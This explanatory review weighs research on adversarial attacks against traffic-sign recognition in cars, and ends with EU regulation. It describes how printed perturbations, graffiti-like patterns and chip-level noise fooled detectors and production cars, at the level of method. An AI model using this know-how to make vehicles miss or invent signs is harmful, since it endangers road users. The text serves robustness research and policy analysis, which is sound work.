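Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, examined whether attacks on stop signs still work after these later steps. They tested signs from three published attacks, all meant to make a detector miss the sign. They filmed the printed signs along the path a car would take, from 45 metres away to 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors found them at each distance. The detectors were Faster R-CNN and three versions of YOLO, another widely used design. A simulated car then received stop-sign detections at the same rates and processed them with a tracker, a planner and a speed controller.

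The attacks' overall success rates against the detectors ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%, but the simulated car never crossed the stop line under any attack, in ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph.

The attacks mostly failed while the car still had room to stop. At 30 mph, it needed about 15 metres. Between 15 and 20 metres, one version of YOLO detected the attacked sign in 90.4% of the pictures, so the tracker had registered the sign before the car needed to brake.

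Wang and colleagues then designed an attack that accounted for the braking distance and the size of the sign in the picture during a real approach. It raised the rate of stop-line violations by around 70%, presumably percentage points, since the rate had been zero. The later steps of a driving system can therefore stop an attack that ignores them, but they are much less effective against one that accounts for them.

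### Changing the image inside the system

In the capsule attacks in earlier sections, the attacker can change the exact numbers that enter the network. To do this in a car, the attacker would have to break into the software or the connection between the camera and the network. An attacker with that much access might have simpler options, such as replacing the classifier's answer.

The attacker would also have to keep up with video. The black-box attack in *SeVuc* took 13 iterations of about 600 queries each, or roughly 7,800 queries, to fool the capsule network with one still image of the "120 km/h" sign, while a camera may take 30 images per second. The attacker could prepare a universal perturbation in advance, but those that Michels and colleagues found for capsule networks were much larger than perturbations made for single images.

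### Changing the scene

An attacker without access to the car can change what its camera sees, for example by putting stickers on a sign. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, consider this the more realistic threat, but harder to carry out. Distance, lighting and the limits of the camera weaken the perturbation.

Distance can weaken a perturbation. Suppose a perturbation for a 32×32 image of a sign makes one pixel 8 levels brighter and the next one 8 levels darker. At twice the distance, the sign fills only 16×16 pixels, and each of these averages four of the original ones, so the two changes cancel out. Sunlight and shadow can also change brightness by far more than 8 levels, and a printer may not reproduce such small differences accurately.

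Attackers can prepare for these effects with a method called expectation over transformation. Instead of fooling the network on one image, they look for a perturbation that works on average over many altered versions of it:

$$\min_\delta\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\,y'\big)\big]$$

Here $y'$ is the wrong class the attacker wants, and $t$ is a random change from a set $T$, such as tilting, resizing or brightening the image. In practice, the attacker also adds a penalty for large perturbations.

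A perturbation that survives all these changes usually has to be stronger. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) found that printed signs needed "relatively aggressive" perturbations to work. They allowed only shades of grey, so that the changes might pass for wear or sun damage. Unlike perturbations that people can't see, these marks are visible, but a driver could see them without suspecting an attack.

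### Tampering with the hardware

A third kind of attacker interferes with the chip that runs the network. Adeyemo and colleagues consider a company that divides a network among several outside chip designers, one of whom is malicious. That designer controls one layer and can add noise to its outputs. Because the scene and the image are unchanged, neither the driver nor anyone who inspects the camera's pictures would see anything unusual.

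In a simulation of this attack with handwritten digits, random noise in a quarter of the values in the output capsules lowered the capsule network's accuracy from 99.6% to 4%. The same noise in an earlier layer left accuracy at 98% or higher, probably because the later layers averaged out much of the noise.

The first result isn't surprising. An output capsule has a length below 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in four of its 16 numbers typically has a length of about 1. The noise is therefore as large as anything the network computes there. An attacker who controls the last layer could also simply make the network output a chosen answer. (An accuracy of 4% is odd for random noise in any case, since guessing among ten digits should be right 10% of the time.)

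Gradient-based noise harmed the capsule network most when it was added to the first convolutional layer, where it reduced accuracy to 8.9%. A convolutional network with the same number of parameters kept 82% accuracy when the attack targeted its first layer, but only 1% when it targeted the last. Adeyemo and colleagues don't give the strength of this noise, so it is hard to say which network is more vulnerable. The experiment does show that damage inside a capsule network can be as harmful as damage to its input.

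### Tests with printed signs

Physical tests on traffic signs have used convolutional networks and, more recently, transformers, which compare patches of an image with each other. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports a test of printed signs made to fool a convolutional network trained on traffic signs. The attack still worked on photographs taken from various angles, but less often as the distance grew. The signs were printed on A4 paper, so they became hard to read at shorter distances than real traffic signs, which are much larger.

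*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test on a real 35 mph sign. The researchers attached two printed bars that covered about 19% of its surface and photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. Two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-34) and two transformers (Swin-T and ViT-B/16) classified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases overall, and in 12 of 16 with the defence that the paper proposes.

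People can see these bars, unlike an invisible perturbation. The distances are also very short for a car, which covers 4.58 metres in a third of a second at 50 km/h. A system on the road would normally have read the sign long before it got that close.

### Tests with production cars

Morgulis and colleagues tested a production car on a track in Israel's Negev desert in 2019. They had no access to the car's sign-recognition system, so they made adversarial speed-limit signs using their own convolutional networks and relied on the signs to fool the car's system too.

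They expected fewer than 5% of the signs to work, so they looked for the best ones before printing any. They displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television, photographed the screen from different positions and classified the photographs with a DenseNet, a convolutional network that they hadn't used to make the signs. About 100 candidates fooled it from more than 90% of the positions where it read the unaltered sign correctly. The researchers chose the final signs from these by hand and drove past them at 30 to 70 km/h.

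Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and they did so on almost every lap. These signs had all passed a strict selection, so the figure is a poor guide to how often an arbitrary adversarial sign would work. It also includes signs that made the recognition system freeze for about a minute. Signs that the car ignored were counted as failures of the attack, although missing a real speed limit could also be dangerous.

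In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) later tested four production cars and got results less favourable to attackers. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs with three published attacks, using either YOLO v5 or Faster R-CNN to make the patterns. They did not know which networks the cars used. Some cars recognised only one kind of sign, so there were 30 combinations of attack, pattern-making network, car and sign to test.

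The attack failed in 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two involved the same car, and in both the attack hid the stop sign on all three runs, but the same attacks didn't hide the speed-limit sign from that car. The tests took place in bright sunlight at 5 mph, so they don't show what would happen at normal speeds or at night.

Wang and colleagues found one likely reason for the failures. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars need to recognise a sign only once, then store the result until they pass its location.

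This memory makes signs harder to hide and false ones easier to plant. Suppose that a car has $n$ independent chances to recognise a sign and the attack succeeds on each with probability $p$. Then the two kinds of attack succeed overall with probabilities of

$$P_{\text{hide}}=p^n \quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{plant}}=1-(1-p)^n$$

If a car takes ten pictures of a sign as it approaches, an attack that works on 90% of pictures hides the sign in all ten in only about 35% of approaches, while an attack that works on just 10% plants a false sign in at least one picture in about 65%. These figures treat the pictures as independent, but consecutive pictures look alike, so the actual difference may be smaller. To make a car read 30 as 80, an attacker may have to prevent every correct reading and also produce at least one wrong one.

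A more recent attack did make production cars detect signs that weren't there. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to create patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but that a detector recognizes as a particular traffic sign. An attacker could put such a pattern on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real sign. The attack worked in 97% of tests on the sign-recognition systems of two car brands, whose networks were again unknown.

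Ma and colleagues also tested how a simulated automated car would respond to a false stop sign. The car made an unnecessary emergency stop in every run with their patterns, and in none with the earlier attacks used for comparison. They call the patterns of earlier pixel-based attacks conspicuous because the noise is easy to see. Their own patterns are just as visible, but people have no reason to take them for traffic signs.

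### Would the result be catastrophic?

Marchisio and colleagues write in *SeVuc* that misleading a capsule network "can be catastrophic for smart CPS [cyber-physical systems], like autonomous vehicles". This may be true, but their experiments support only the first step, that a digital perturbation can make a capsule network misclassify a sign.

Only one of the successful image changes in *SeVuc* stayed within the paper's limit on visibility. It made the network read a "120 km/h" sign as "Double curve". This error might not be very dangerous, since a car that acted on it might slow down for a bend that didn't exist, or keep to the previous speed limit. Reading a stop sign as a speed limit would be much worse. The danger depends on which two signs are confused and on the traffic, and *SeVuc* doesn't examine either factor.

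To cause a catastrophe, the perturbation would also have to reach the network in a moving car and keep working long enough that the tracker didn't discard the error. The planner would have to act on the error, and the car's response would have to cause a collision that neither the driver nor another sensor prevented. Nobody has tested any of these steps with a capsule network.

Studies of networks other than capsule networks provide evidence for most of the steps from a misread image to a crash. Printed signs have fooled moving production cars, and false or hidden stop signs have made simulated cars brake or fail to stop. These studies assume the last step, from a wrong manoeuvre to a crash. That assumption is plausible, since a sudden stop in fast traffic can cause a rear-end collision, but the studies don't show how likely a collision would be.

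### Why high accuracy is not enough

The capsule network in *SeVuc* classified 97.6% of unaltered signs correctly, but that doesn't limit how often an attack could succeed. The error rate on unaltered images depends only on how the network classifies those images, while the error rate under attack depends on how it classifies every version of them within the attacker's budget. The error rate under attack can't be lower, because the attacker may change nothing, but it can be as high as 100%. A network could classify every test image correctly and still have an adversarial input near each one, and Gu and colleagues' ResNet18 came close to this.

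Taking repeated pictures doesn't solve the problem either. If a classifier misread 2.4% of pictures and its errors were independent, the chance of ten errors in a row would be less than one in a quadrillion. But errors caused by fog or a dirty sign are far from independent, and an attacker tries to make the classifier misread every picture. A manufacturer therefore can't work out the risk of an attack from the number of errors in ordinary driving.

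### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, though it doesn't apply directly to cars. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't specify how large a change to an input a system must withstand, or how accurate it must remain on changed inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and argues that technical standards will have to connect the legal terms with machine-learning research.

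Cars are in Section B of the Act's Annex I, which lists products covered mainly by their own safety laws. The current text of Article 2, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies only a few of the Act's articles to high-risk AI in these products, and Article 15 isn't one of them. But the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain new rules for vehicles, so a duty similar to Article 15's could later apply to cars.

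For products in Section A of the same annex, Article 15 can apply directly only if the AI system counts as high-risk. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for convenience, automation or user assistance don't qualify. Depending on its stated purpose, a machine's camera software could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules even if an error could cause harm. The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

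In the European Union, an authority has to grant a new car model type approval before the manufacturer can sell it. Squire Patton Boggs' *AI Act and the Auto Sector* lists automatic emergency braking and emergency lane-keeping among the safety features this process covers. Additional requirements for detecting pedestrians and cyclists took effect in July 2026. These rules concern which features a car has and how they perform, not whether its classifier withstands adversarial inputs.

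The closest requirement is in UN Regulation No. 155, which is also part of European type approval. Manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks, reduce them and test their countermeasures. They could include adversarial signs in that assessment, but the regulation sets no pass mark for a classifier under attack.
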